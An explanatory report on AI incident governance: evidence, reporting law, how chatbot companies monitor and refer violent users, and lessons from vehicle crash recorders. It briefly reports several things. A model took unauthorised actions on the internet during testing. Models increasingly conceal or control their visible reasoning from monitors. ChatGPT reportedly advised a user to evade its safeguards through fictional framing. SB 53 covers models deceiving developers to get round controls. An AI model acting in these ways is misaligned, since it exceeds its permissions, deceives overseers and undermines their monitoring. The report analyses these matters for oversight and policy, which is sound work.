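Some of the relevant evidence never enters the deployer's logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor all the context that users give a model. When several organisations each hold part of the evidence, as with the bank's chatbot, they can also miss a pattern. Suppose a fault in a model causes one strange answer at each of forty banks. Each bank might dismiss its case as a fluke, and nobody would see the pattern unless the banks shared reports.

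The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, also lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, but notes that responsibility for those risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. Outside testers hold evidence as well. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

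Even complete logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Automated monitors help, but they can produce more alerts than people can check. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents at cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Monitors probably miss a larger share than that, because the analysis could not count incidents that nobody noticed.

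Harm spread thinly among many people is especially hard to detect from inside a company. If a chatbot gives slightly bad advice about a medicine, each conversation may look normal, and the first useful signal may be a patient's complaint. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want the public to have ways to report incidents. They also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely.

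Models' written reasoning, which has been some of the most useful evidence in these cases, is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Future investigators may have to rely more on records of actions, which show what an agent did but leave its reasons more open to dispute.

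### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell the authorities when they discover a serious incident. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

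According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days otherwise. This period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it may not start for months if nobody reads the logs. Article 73 probably would not have covered the Claude break-ins, because they happened while Anthropic was testing models, not through a high-risk system on the market.

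The European Commission's reporting form lets companies report an incident while they are still investigating it. They first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in a final report. That seems wise, given that Anthropic published its first explanation six days after finding three of the incidents and later revised it. The form is less clear about dates. For example, it doesn't specify whether an incident's end date is when the company repaired the system or when the harm stopped.

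The Act's definition also leaves out near misses. If researchers found a flaw like EchoLeak in a high-risk system before anyone used it to cause harm, Article 73 would not require the provider to report it. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, requires some reports before anyone is hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

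## Can monitoring find users who are about to cause harm?

Monitoring can find people who write about violence, but it is much worse at identifying which of them will act. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager. Staff banned the account without telling the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. In September 2026, according to a Florida arrest report, Anthropic did tell the police about a user, who later said she treated Claude like a diary, though nobody knows whether she would have hurt anyone.

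### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Automated systems scan chats and account behaviour for signs of misuse. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploads with known illegal files.
2. Trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the person's earlier use. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or escalate the case.
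3. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI bans the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators look more closely at a small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, and assess the overall risk using structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

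Most bans for violence stop at the third step. OpenAI does not publish the structured criteria, but it says a risk can count as imminent and credible even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility makes sense because few people planning an attack would tell a chatbot all three, but it also leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the chat.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). On a separate help page, Anthropic sets a stricter rule, promising not to disclose user data in response to government requests without valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that could lead to imminent physical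 harm or death.

*Anthropic's new privacy policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the help page makes a stronger promise than the privacy policy, and that the policy is the binding text. The two documents also cover different situations. The help page is about responding to police requests and doesn't mention law-enforcement referrals, in which a company itself decides to report a user. Someone who read only the help page could easily conclude that no officer would see their chats without a warrant or an emergency request.

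### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account and did not contact the police.

Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some OpenAI employees disagreed. They saw the chats as a possible warning of real violence and wanted the company's leaders to tell the police.

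Van Rootselaar then used another account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the second account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

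In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the account it had banned in June. He wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently started to loosen them before the shooting. It does not seem to have reviewed earlier bans at that point. According to Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, OpenAI did not agree to review past cases under the new criteria until March. If it had done this as soon as the criteria changed, it might have referred the account before the attack.

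It is unclear whether a referral would have helped. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that month that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, is more doubtful. The police already knew the shooter well. They had made several mental-health calls to her home, she had been in hospital involuntarily more than once, and officers had seized guns from the household, though their lawful owner later petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have told the police little new, but it might also have persuaded someone to keep the guns out of the house. OpenAI didn't know about the guns, and the police couldn't assess them together with chats they didn't know about.

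The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction. If that is right, the same framing could have misled a classifier or a human reviewer, because both have to allow fiction about murder.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

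In October, the dispute widened to include the province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator whose office was investigating and had ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order, according to a statement from the office quoted in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

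On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the California cases, ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons to keep the logs secret. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

### The Florida arrest

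According to the arrest report, a woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators stated in the report that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and that a human review team looked at them because they were so severe, then reported them. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff later told a local television station that she said she used AI like a "diary".

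Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October, so Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) cautions that the account of events comes from investigators, not the company.

Prosecutors charged the woman with a felony under a Florida law on written threats of violence. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the law applies only if the writer makes the threat in a way that lets another person view it. A chat with Claude might meet that condition because Anthropic's reviewers can open it, in which case the monitoring that exposed the threat would also be part of what made it a crime. A paper diary in a locked drawer presumably wouldn't meet it.

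The facts of the two cases differ too much to support a contrast between a cautious company and a vigilant one. Investigators say the Florida messages named a target and mentioned a gun. If so, they would probably have met even OpenAI's stricter criteria of June 2025. OpenAI concluded that the Tumbler Ridge account contained no comparable sign of planning.

The cases also show why companies find it hard to learn from their referrals. When a company fails to report someone who goes on to kill, the failure eventually becomes public. But when it reports someone and no attack follows, the outcome looks the same whether the police prevented an attack or frightened a person who was only venting. Tumbler Ridge is also easier to judge in hindsight, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar accounts it banned in 2025 whose owners never hurt anybody.

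### When the user is the person at risk

Companies' systems also look for users who might harm themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

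If the complaint is right about the flags, the system detected warning signs in message after message, but no person acted on its scores. At Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, people read the chats and decided against a referral.

OpenAI has since added more people it can alert. The parental controls it introduced in autumn 2025 can notify parents when the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but the alerts don't include the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Its published threshold for calling the police refers only to harm to others. When users are themselves at risk, ChatGPT offers crisis lines and suggests contacting a professional or someone they trust.

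A mistaken alert to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken visit from armed officers, so it makes sense for a company to alert a parent on weaker evidence. An alert can still do harm, though, since some teenagers are in distress because of their parents.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people if dangerous ones are rare enough. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

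Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, and one in a million of them, or 900 people, will attempt serious violence this year. A classifier flags 90% of these people and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless people who were flagged and 10% of the dangerous ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | About 900 million |
| After the classifier | 810 | About 900,000 |
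| After human review | 729 | About 9,000 |

Before review, fewer than one flag in a thousand identifies a dangerous user. After review, 729 of the remaining flags, out of about 9,729, do so. That is about 7%, or about twelve harmless users for every dangerous one. The process also misses 171 dangerous users, 90 at the first stage and 81 at the second.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous users who stay on the list, and *f* the share of harmless users who stay on it, then

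share of listed users who are dangerous = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, *p* is one in a million, *s* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and *f* is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Harmless users make up most of the list because a harmless user's chance of ending up on it is ten times the chance that a random user is dangerous.

Reducing *f* helps much more than improving *s*. If the classifier and the reviewers caught every dangerous user, the share of dangerous users on the final list would rise only to about 9%. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless person in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the share would rise to about 45%. A tenfold increase in the number of dangerous users would have the same effect, so monitoring should work better for common risks, such as suicidal distress, than for mass shootings.

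The example probably overestimates how many false flags reviewers would clear. Clearing 99% of them would be easy if the classifier's mistakes were obvious, such as flagging a chef who asks how to break down a carcass. But a reviewer reads much the same text as the classifier, so both may mistake a convincing revenge fantasy for a real plan.

A list on which 7% of the users are real threats still has some value. A one-in-fourteen chance that someone is about to attempt serious violence is alarming, and most people would want somebody to check. The kind of check matters. Looking up whether each person recently bought a gun would intrude somewhat on the privacy of the 9,000 harmless users, but sending armed officers to everyone's home would frighten thousands of people and might get some of them hurt.

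Real error rates are scarce. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. This is not an error rate for threats of violence, since the bans cover every kind of breach and most banned users never appealed. The reversals do show that a company can make tens of thousands of bans in six months that it later admits were mistakes.

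### What the companies publish

Both companies publish how often governments ask them for user data. The table gives OpenAI's figures from its report on the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (such as name, email or payment details) | 224 | 146 | 620 |
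| Content (prompts, replies and files) | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI's policy (2026) normally requires US authorities to have a search warrant to obtain user content, but only a subpoena for account details. In an emergency, officers can request data without either, but must explain why there is no time to get one. OpenAI granted only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025.

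Each kind of request roughly doubled or nearly tripled in six months, but the totals are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic received even fewer in the second half of 2025, with 20 requests for account details, two for content and none in an emergency. These figures exclude US national-security demands because the law lets companies report those only in broad ranges.

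These statistics cover only cases in which a government asked first, so they would not include the Florida referral as the arrest report describes it. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's transparency page gives the number of users the company has reported to the police for threats of violence. Both pages do give the number of reports each company makes on its own initiative to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079. Publishing a similar count of violence referrals seems feasible. If companies also published how many referrals led the police to find a real threat, outsiders could replace some of the invented numbers above with actual ones.

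### Should the law require companies to report threats?

In the United States, a company that sees a user planning a shooting may tell the police but doesn't have to. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the Stored Communications Act generally stops communications companies from giving customers' data to the government, but makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. No US law requires companies to use that exception. Canada's privacy law also permits such disclosures without requiring them.

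It is uncertain whether the Act protects ChatGPT users. In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than finding that it doesn't apply. If later courts rule that it doesn't, the limits on what OpenAI can voluntarily give the government may depend mostly on its own policies.

Van Dort wants lawmakers to create a duty to report, modeled on child protection law. American companies that learn of child sexual exploitation on their services must report it to the CyberTipline or face fines, which can reach $850,000 for the largest companies. For threats of violence, companies would send content that their algorithms flag as seriously dangerous to a similar tipline, where a body of experts trained to assess threats would decide what to pass to the police. This would take the decision away from companies, which have their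 own reputations and costs to consider. Van Dort adds that the European Union already requires large online platforms to report suspected threats to life, so a duty would not be new to companies that operate there.

The comparison with child protection is limited because about 84% of Anthropic's CyberTipline reports came from matching uploads against known images, and there is no equivalent list of known threats. The same sentence can be a plan, a lyric or a joke. In the illustration above, a tipline that received every algorithmic flag would get about 900,000 a year, or nearly 2,500 a day, and fewer than one in a thousand would be real threats.

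Diab opposes a duty to report for related reasons. Assessing threats is hard even for professionals who consider a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons as well as their words, and an AI company usually has only the words. If it faced penalties for staying silent, it would protect itself by reporting anything ambiguous, and the police would have to sort through the reports. Diab also expects that people would stop using chatbots to think through difficult emotions, but this prediction about honest use needs its own evidence.

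The argument about context is weaker than it looks, because if a company can't interpret a worrying chat without knowing about the guns, that could be a reason to pass the chat to someone who does know. Diab considers an independent agency that would screen companies' reports, as Canada's financial-intelligence agency does for suspicious bank transactions, but objects that it would still be working from fragments of conversation. That's true unless the agency could also consult police and health records, which might have let it connect the Tumbler Ridge chats with the seized guns. But many people would find a government body that holds flagged private conversations alongside medical histories more worrying than the problem it is meant to solve.

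The wording of a duty to report matters at least as much as whether one exists. A duty limited to imminent and credible threats would probably have changed nothing in June 2025, since OpenAI had decided that the account didn't contain one. Van Dort concedes that a law might not resolve cases like this. A broader duty might have covered the account, along with many accounts belonging to harmless people. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian legal scholar who thinks a reporting rule should be considered, told The Canadian Press that "it's really hard to write this appropriately" without side effects.

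The child-protection law requires companies to report material they know about, but not to search for it. A similar law on violence might lead companies to monitor users less closely, because a company that monitors would have more to report, and more chances of being fined, than one that doesn't. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to scan chats, but that would mean ordering the surveillance of everyone's conversations.

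Diab would prefer governments and companies to agree on voluntary standards, drawing on mental-health and police expertise. This would avoid the incentive to over-report, but the public would have little way of knowing whether companies followed the standards. Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would address part of that problem. Companies would have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they alert them, according to *Bill C-34*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

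The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would also require chatbot services to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations". The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to act cautiously. That concern is fair for the emergency measures but much less so for the disclosure rule, because publishing a count of referrals doesn't require a company to report any more users.

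## What have vehicle crash recorders achieved?

Crash recorders have given investigators good evidence of what drivers and cars did in the seconds before a crash, but there is much less evidence that the recorders make anyone drive more safely.

### How a crash recorder works

An event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the module that controls a car's airbags. While the car is running, the recorder keeps the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory and continually overwrites them, so an uneventful drive leaves no record. A crash triggers the recorder to copy those seconds to permanent memory. Capacitors, which store a little electricity, power the copying if the crash cuts off the battery.

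The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sets the rules for these devices in 49 CFR Part 563. The original version, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), requires every recorder to save 15 data elements, including the car's speed, the change in speed during the crash, and whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. If the airbags deploy, the recorder must lock its memory so that nothing can overwrite the crash data. If they don't, a later crash can replace the record.

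The rule requires carmakers to ensure that investigators can buy a tool to read the recorder, and to mention the recorder in the owner's manual. It doesn't require the car to send this data anywhere, and reading the recorder normally means going to the car.

A crash that doesn't deploy the airbags triggers the recorder only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car that much, so a collision that kills someone could leave no record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger recording. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the rule's latest major revision, did not change the trigger because the revision covered only how long and how often recorders take readings.

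Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder, and no US rule requires one. In 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring recorders, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car already had one. It estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have a recorder that meets Part 563.

### From 5 seconds to 20

Under the 2006 rule, recorders save 5 seconds of pre-crash data, with readings taken twice a second. The 2024 revision raises this to 20 seconds, with readings taken 10 times a second. Counting the first reading, this increases the readings for each data element from 11 to 201, about 18 times as many. The change covers seven elements, including speed, accelerator, brake and steering, but steering data must meet the new standard only if the recorder saves it.

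Congress had told NHTSA in 2015 to work out how many seconds of pre-crash data investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech first checked existing crash records and found that 5 seconds often missed the start of the driver's reaction. The recorders failed to capture the start of steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. The researchers then used data from cars monitored continuously during ordinary driving, and estimated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases. Excluding intersections, 12.3 seconds would be enough.

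The faster sampling matters because a 2 Hz recorder can miss a brake press that starts and ends between two readings. NHTSA tested a Toyota recorder and found that it could miss accelerator presses in the same way.

Carmakers and engineers objected. General Motors said eight seconds was more than enough. SAE International, an engineering standards body, complained that few of the older recorders in the study saved steering data. It also said the study measured how long drivers' actions last but did not test whether longer records help explain crashes. NHTSA replied that drivers' errors contribute to most crashes, so investigators need to see what the driver did. That is reasonable, but NHTSA did not count how many past investigations would have reached a different conclusion with 20 seconds of data, and it concedes that the safety benefit is hard to quantify.

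The longer recording was due in September 2027. After carmakers protested that some models would need bigger memory chips and capacitors, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the rule in May. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030 and all from September 2031. NHTSA expects the delay to save the industry $36 million to $90 million. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress set.

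Even the longer record, with seven elements of 201 samples each, holds only about 1,400 numbers, which take up less space than a page of typed text. Nobody can tell from them where the driver was going or why.

### Who controls the data

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or the person leasing it. According to NHTSA's summary, others may retrieve the data only with the owner's consent, under a court or administrative order, or for safety research that does not identify anyone. But the Act covers only the recorder, not the driving data that many modern cars send to their manufacturers.

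Courts have disagreed about whether the police need a warrant to download a car's crash data. In *People v. Diaz* (2013), a California appeals court found that a driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in her speed and braking on a public road, since anyone could have observed them. A Florida appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Worsham* (2017), after police downloaded data from an impounded car without a warrant. In *Mobley v. State* (2019), Georgia's Supreme Court also ruled against the police, on the narrower ground that officers had physically entered the car to get the data.

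European law puts more limits on the record itself. Recorders have been compulsory in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires their data to be anonymised, so a recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that would identify the car or its owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis. These rules should prevent a crash database from being used to identify drivers. They protect drivers less at the roadside, because an investigator who reads the recorder at the scene knows whose car it is.

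The same objection applies to NHTSA's claim that longer recordings create no new privacy risk because recorders hold no personally identifiable data. The strongest protection is probably that the data stays in the car and covers only a few seconds.

Few people seem to mind crash recorders, though the evidence is thin. The proposal for 20 seconds of recording drew only 21 comments. SAE International and the carmakers' trade association raised privacy concerns, and both also objected to the cost. There may be few complaints because drivers accept the recorders, or because they have never read about them in the owner's manual.

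### Toyota's unintended acceleration

The best-known use of crash recorders was in the US inquiry into unintended acceleration in Toyotas. By early 2011, Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. Many people suspected the electronic throttle was also at fault, and NHTSA asked NASA's engineers to examine it.

Investigators had faced similar complaints before they had recorders to consult. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* describes an inquiry into the Audi 5000 in the 1980s. NHTSA had received 556 complaints of unintended acceleration for every 100,000 of these cars, compared with 28 per 100,000 across all cars. Many drivers said the brakes had failed just as the car surged forward. The investigators found no combination of faults that would cause both problems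 and leave no physical trace, so they concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The reasoning was sound, but it relied on the absence of evidence, and a driver who was sure they had been braking had little reason to accept it.

NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes 58 field inspections between March and August 2010. Staff examined the crash scene and the car, read the car's crash recorder, and interviewed the people involved.

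| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| Floor mat had trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

In 29 of the 39 pedal-error cases, the recorder showed no braking. In another six, braking began only in the last second or so. In 35 of the 39, the driver kept the accelerator down or pressed it harder as the crash approached. Most of these incidents began at 15 mph or less, often while the driver was parking.

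In the floor-mat case, by contrast, the recorder data supported the driver's account. The accelerator signal was high and constant, and the brake light was on throughout, as one would expect from a driver braking hard against a trapped pedal.

These records needed checking before anyone could rely on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) noted that automotive experts, and even Toyota, had questioned the reliability of such data. The reading tools were also prototypes, so NHTSA compared the recordings with physical evidence from each crash, drove test cars fitted with separate instruments, and read the same recorder with every kit it had. It also investigated a fatal crash whose recorder data had been publicly disputed, and found that the pre-crash readings were consistent with the circumstances.

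Even a recorder that works perfectly saves the signal from the accelerator pedal, not the position of the driver's foot, so an electronic fault that imitated a pressed pedal could look like a driver's mistake. NASA found that two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle in some Toyotas, but neither agency found evidence that this had happened on the road. Such a fault would also leave the brakes working, so it would not explain why 29 drivers had apparently never touched them.

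NHTSA chose the 58 incidents from crashes with accessible data, and about half came from consumers' complaints. Because the sample was not random, it can't be used to estimate what share of all unintended acceleration comes from pedal errors. NHTSA attributed the few long, high-speed incidents mainly to trapped pedals and did not think pedal errors explained them.

The finding of driver error left open whether the car's design had contributed. Of the 39 drivers, 31 were 55 or older, and NHTSA acknowledged that pedal placement might make mistakes more likely. The agency planned to study pedal placement and considered requiring systems that give the brake priority over the accelerator.

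### Two Tesla crashes

Vehicle data can also correct a driver's account of a crash in a car that partly drives itself. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a grandmother inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). The car's data showed that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the federal crash investigators' preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

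The driver's statement was partly true, since he had switched the software on. A record containing only "self-driving: on" would have pointed investigators towards the wrong cause. The data does not show why he pressed the pedal, and the investigation is still open.

An earlier crash shows what can happen when the manufacturer holds the best evidence. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

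Within about three minutes, the car had sent Tesla a file containing video, recorder data and other readings, then deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). When the victims' lawyers asked for the file, Tesla told them it didn't exist. A hacker working for the lawyers found the data on a chip from the car, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, as The Spokesman-Review recounts.

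In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the damages.

The missing file is too simple an explanation for the verdict. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two experts on vehicle data and safety put more weight on Autopilot's design, which let drivers use it on unsuitable roads and did too little to check that they were paying attention. Neither expert suggested that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury.

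Still, the victims' lawyers needed a hacker to get evidence that the manufacturer already had. An ordinary crash recorder reduces this problem because its data stays in the car and independent investigators can buy the tool to read it. The file that went to Tesla was much more detailed, but outsiders depended on the company to admit that it existed.

### What Tesla's remote telemetry missed

A manufacturer that collects data from its cars over the mobile network can still miss crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which reports the results of its Autopilot investigation, found that Tesla was unaware of some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. To send the data, a car needs a mobile signal and an antenna that survives the impact. Tesla also received data mostly from crashes that set off the airbags or similar protective devices, and airbags deployed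 in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police in 2021.

The 18% covers all makes of car, and Autopilot crashes may be more or less severe than average, so the figure does not mean Tesla missed 82% of Autopilot crashes. NHTSA did not estimate how many Tesla had missed but concluded that the gaps left the true crash rate uncertain. This also makes Tesla's own safety statistics harder to interpret, since they typically report miles driven per crash that sets off one of these devices.

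Most of the other carmakers NHTSA asked had even less information, because they relied mainly on customers to report crashes. A company with better telemetry can therefore appear to have more crashes because it hears about more of them. NHTSA allowed for this by looking at what happened in each crash as well as the number of crashes.

It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and set aside 131 as indeterminate. It had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. Recorder data and vehicle logs showed how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, they braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

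NHTSA concluded from this evidence that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers' attention on the road. In December 2023, after discussions with the regulator, Tesla recalled every model equipped with the system. The data was enough to establish a pattern and prompt a recall, even though nobody could calculate a reliable crash rate from it.

### Recording who was in control

Ordinary crash recorders date from a time when a person was always driving. The National Transportation Safety Board told NHTSA that, to understand crashes involving driver assistance, investigators need more data than Part 563 requires. Some carmakers voluntarily record whether features such as adaptive cruise control were on, but the 2024 revision of Part 563 did not require it.

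A separate device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), addresses this gap. Under UN Regulation No. 157, cars with automated lane-keeping must log each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. They must also log how a driver overrides it, such as by braking or accelerating. The DSSAD keeps a list of events over a long period, whereas an EDR saves dense readings from a few seconds.

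German law also requires cars with highly automated driving to store the time and the car's position whenever control passes between the person and the system. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident. These records help settle whether the person or the system was driving, but they also reveal some of the places the car has been.

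In its comments to NHTSA, a group from the engineering association IEEE called the DSSAD a "Scientific Witness" that shows whether a human or the machine was driving. The group also warned that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete recorder data, and proposed locking the data with encrypted keys that the owner would control.

A log of who was in control would not settle every dispute about responsibility. NHTSA's Autopilot review included 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off automatic steering by accident when turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. A log would correctly show that the driver was steering in these cases, but the driver may not have known that automatic steering was off.

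### Does recording make driving safer?

Recorders can improve safety indirectly when investigators use the data to find a fault and manufacturers fix it. They might also make drivers more careful, but drivers who don't know their car has one are unlikely to change how they drive. Researchers have therefore studied company fleets, where drivers know about the recorder and a manager may see the data.

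The most encouraging trial is by Wouters and Bos (2000), *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*. They followed 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders, in 11 Belgian and Dutch fleets, and compared the change in crashes after installation with the change in similar vehicles without recorders. They estimated that the recorders cut crashes by about 20%. But results varied from fleet to fleet, the researchers did not assign vehicles at random, and drivers also received feedback on their driving.

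A German study by Heinzmann and Schade (2003) found no such benefit from fitting recorders to young drivers' cars. The results may differ because an employee has a boss who can act on the data, while a young person in their own car may expect nobody to look at it unless there is a crash.

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers*, tried to separate the effect of recording from the effect of responding to what was recorded. One group of vehicles recorded risky driving without giving drivers any feedback. In a second group, warning lights alerted drivers to harsh manoeuvres. In a third, drivers had the lights and supervisors also coached them using video from the vehicle. Risky driving fell significantly more in the coached group than in either of the others, and lights alone reduced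 it no more than silent recording did. The study measured risky manoeuvres, which are much more common than crashes but only a proxy for them.

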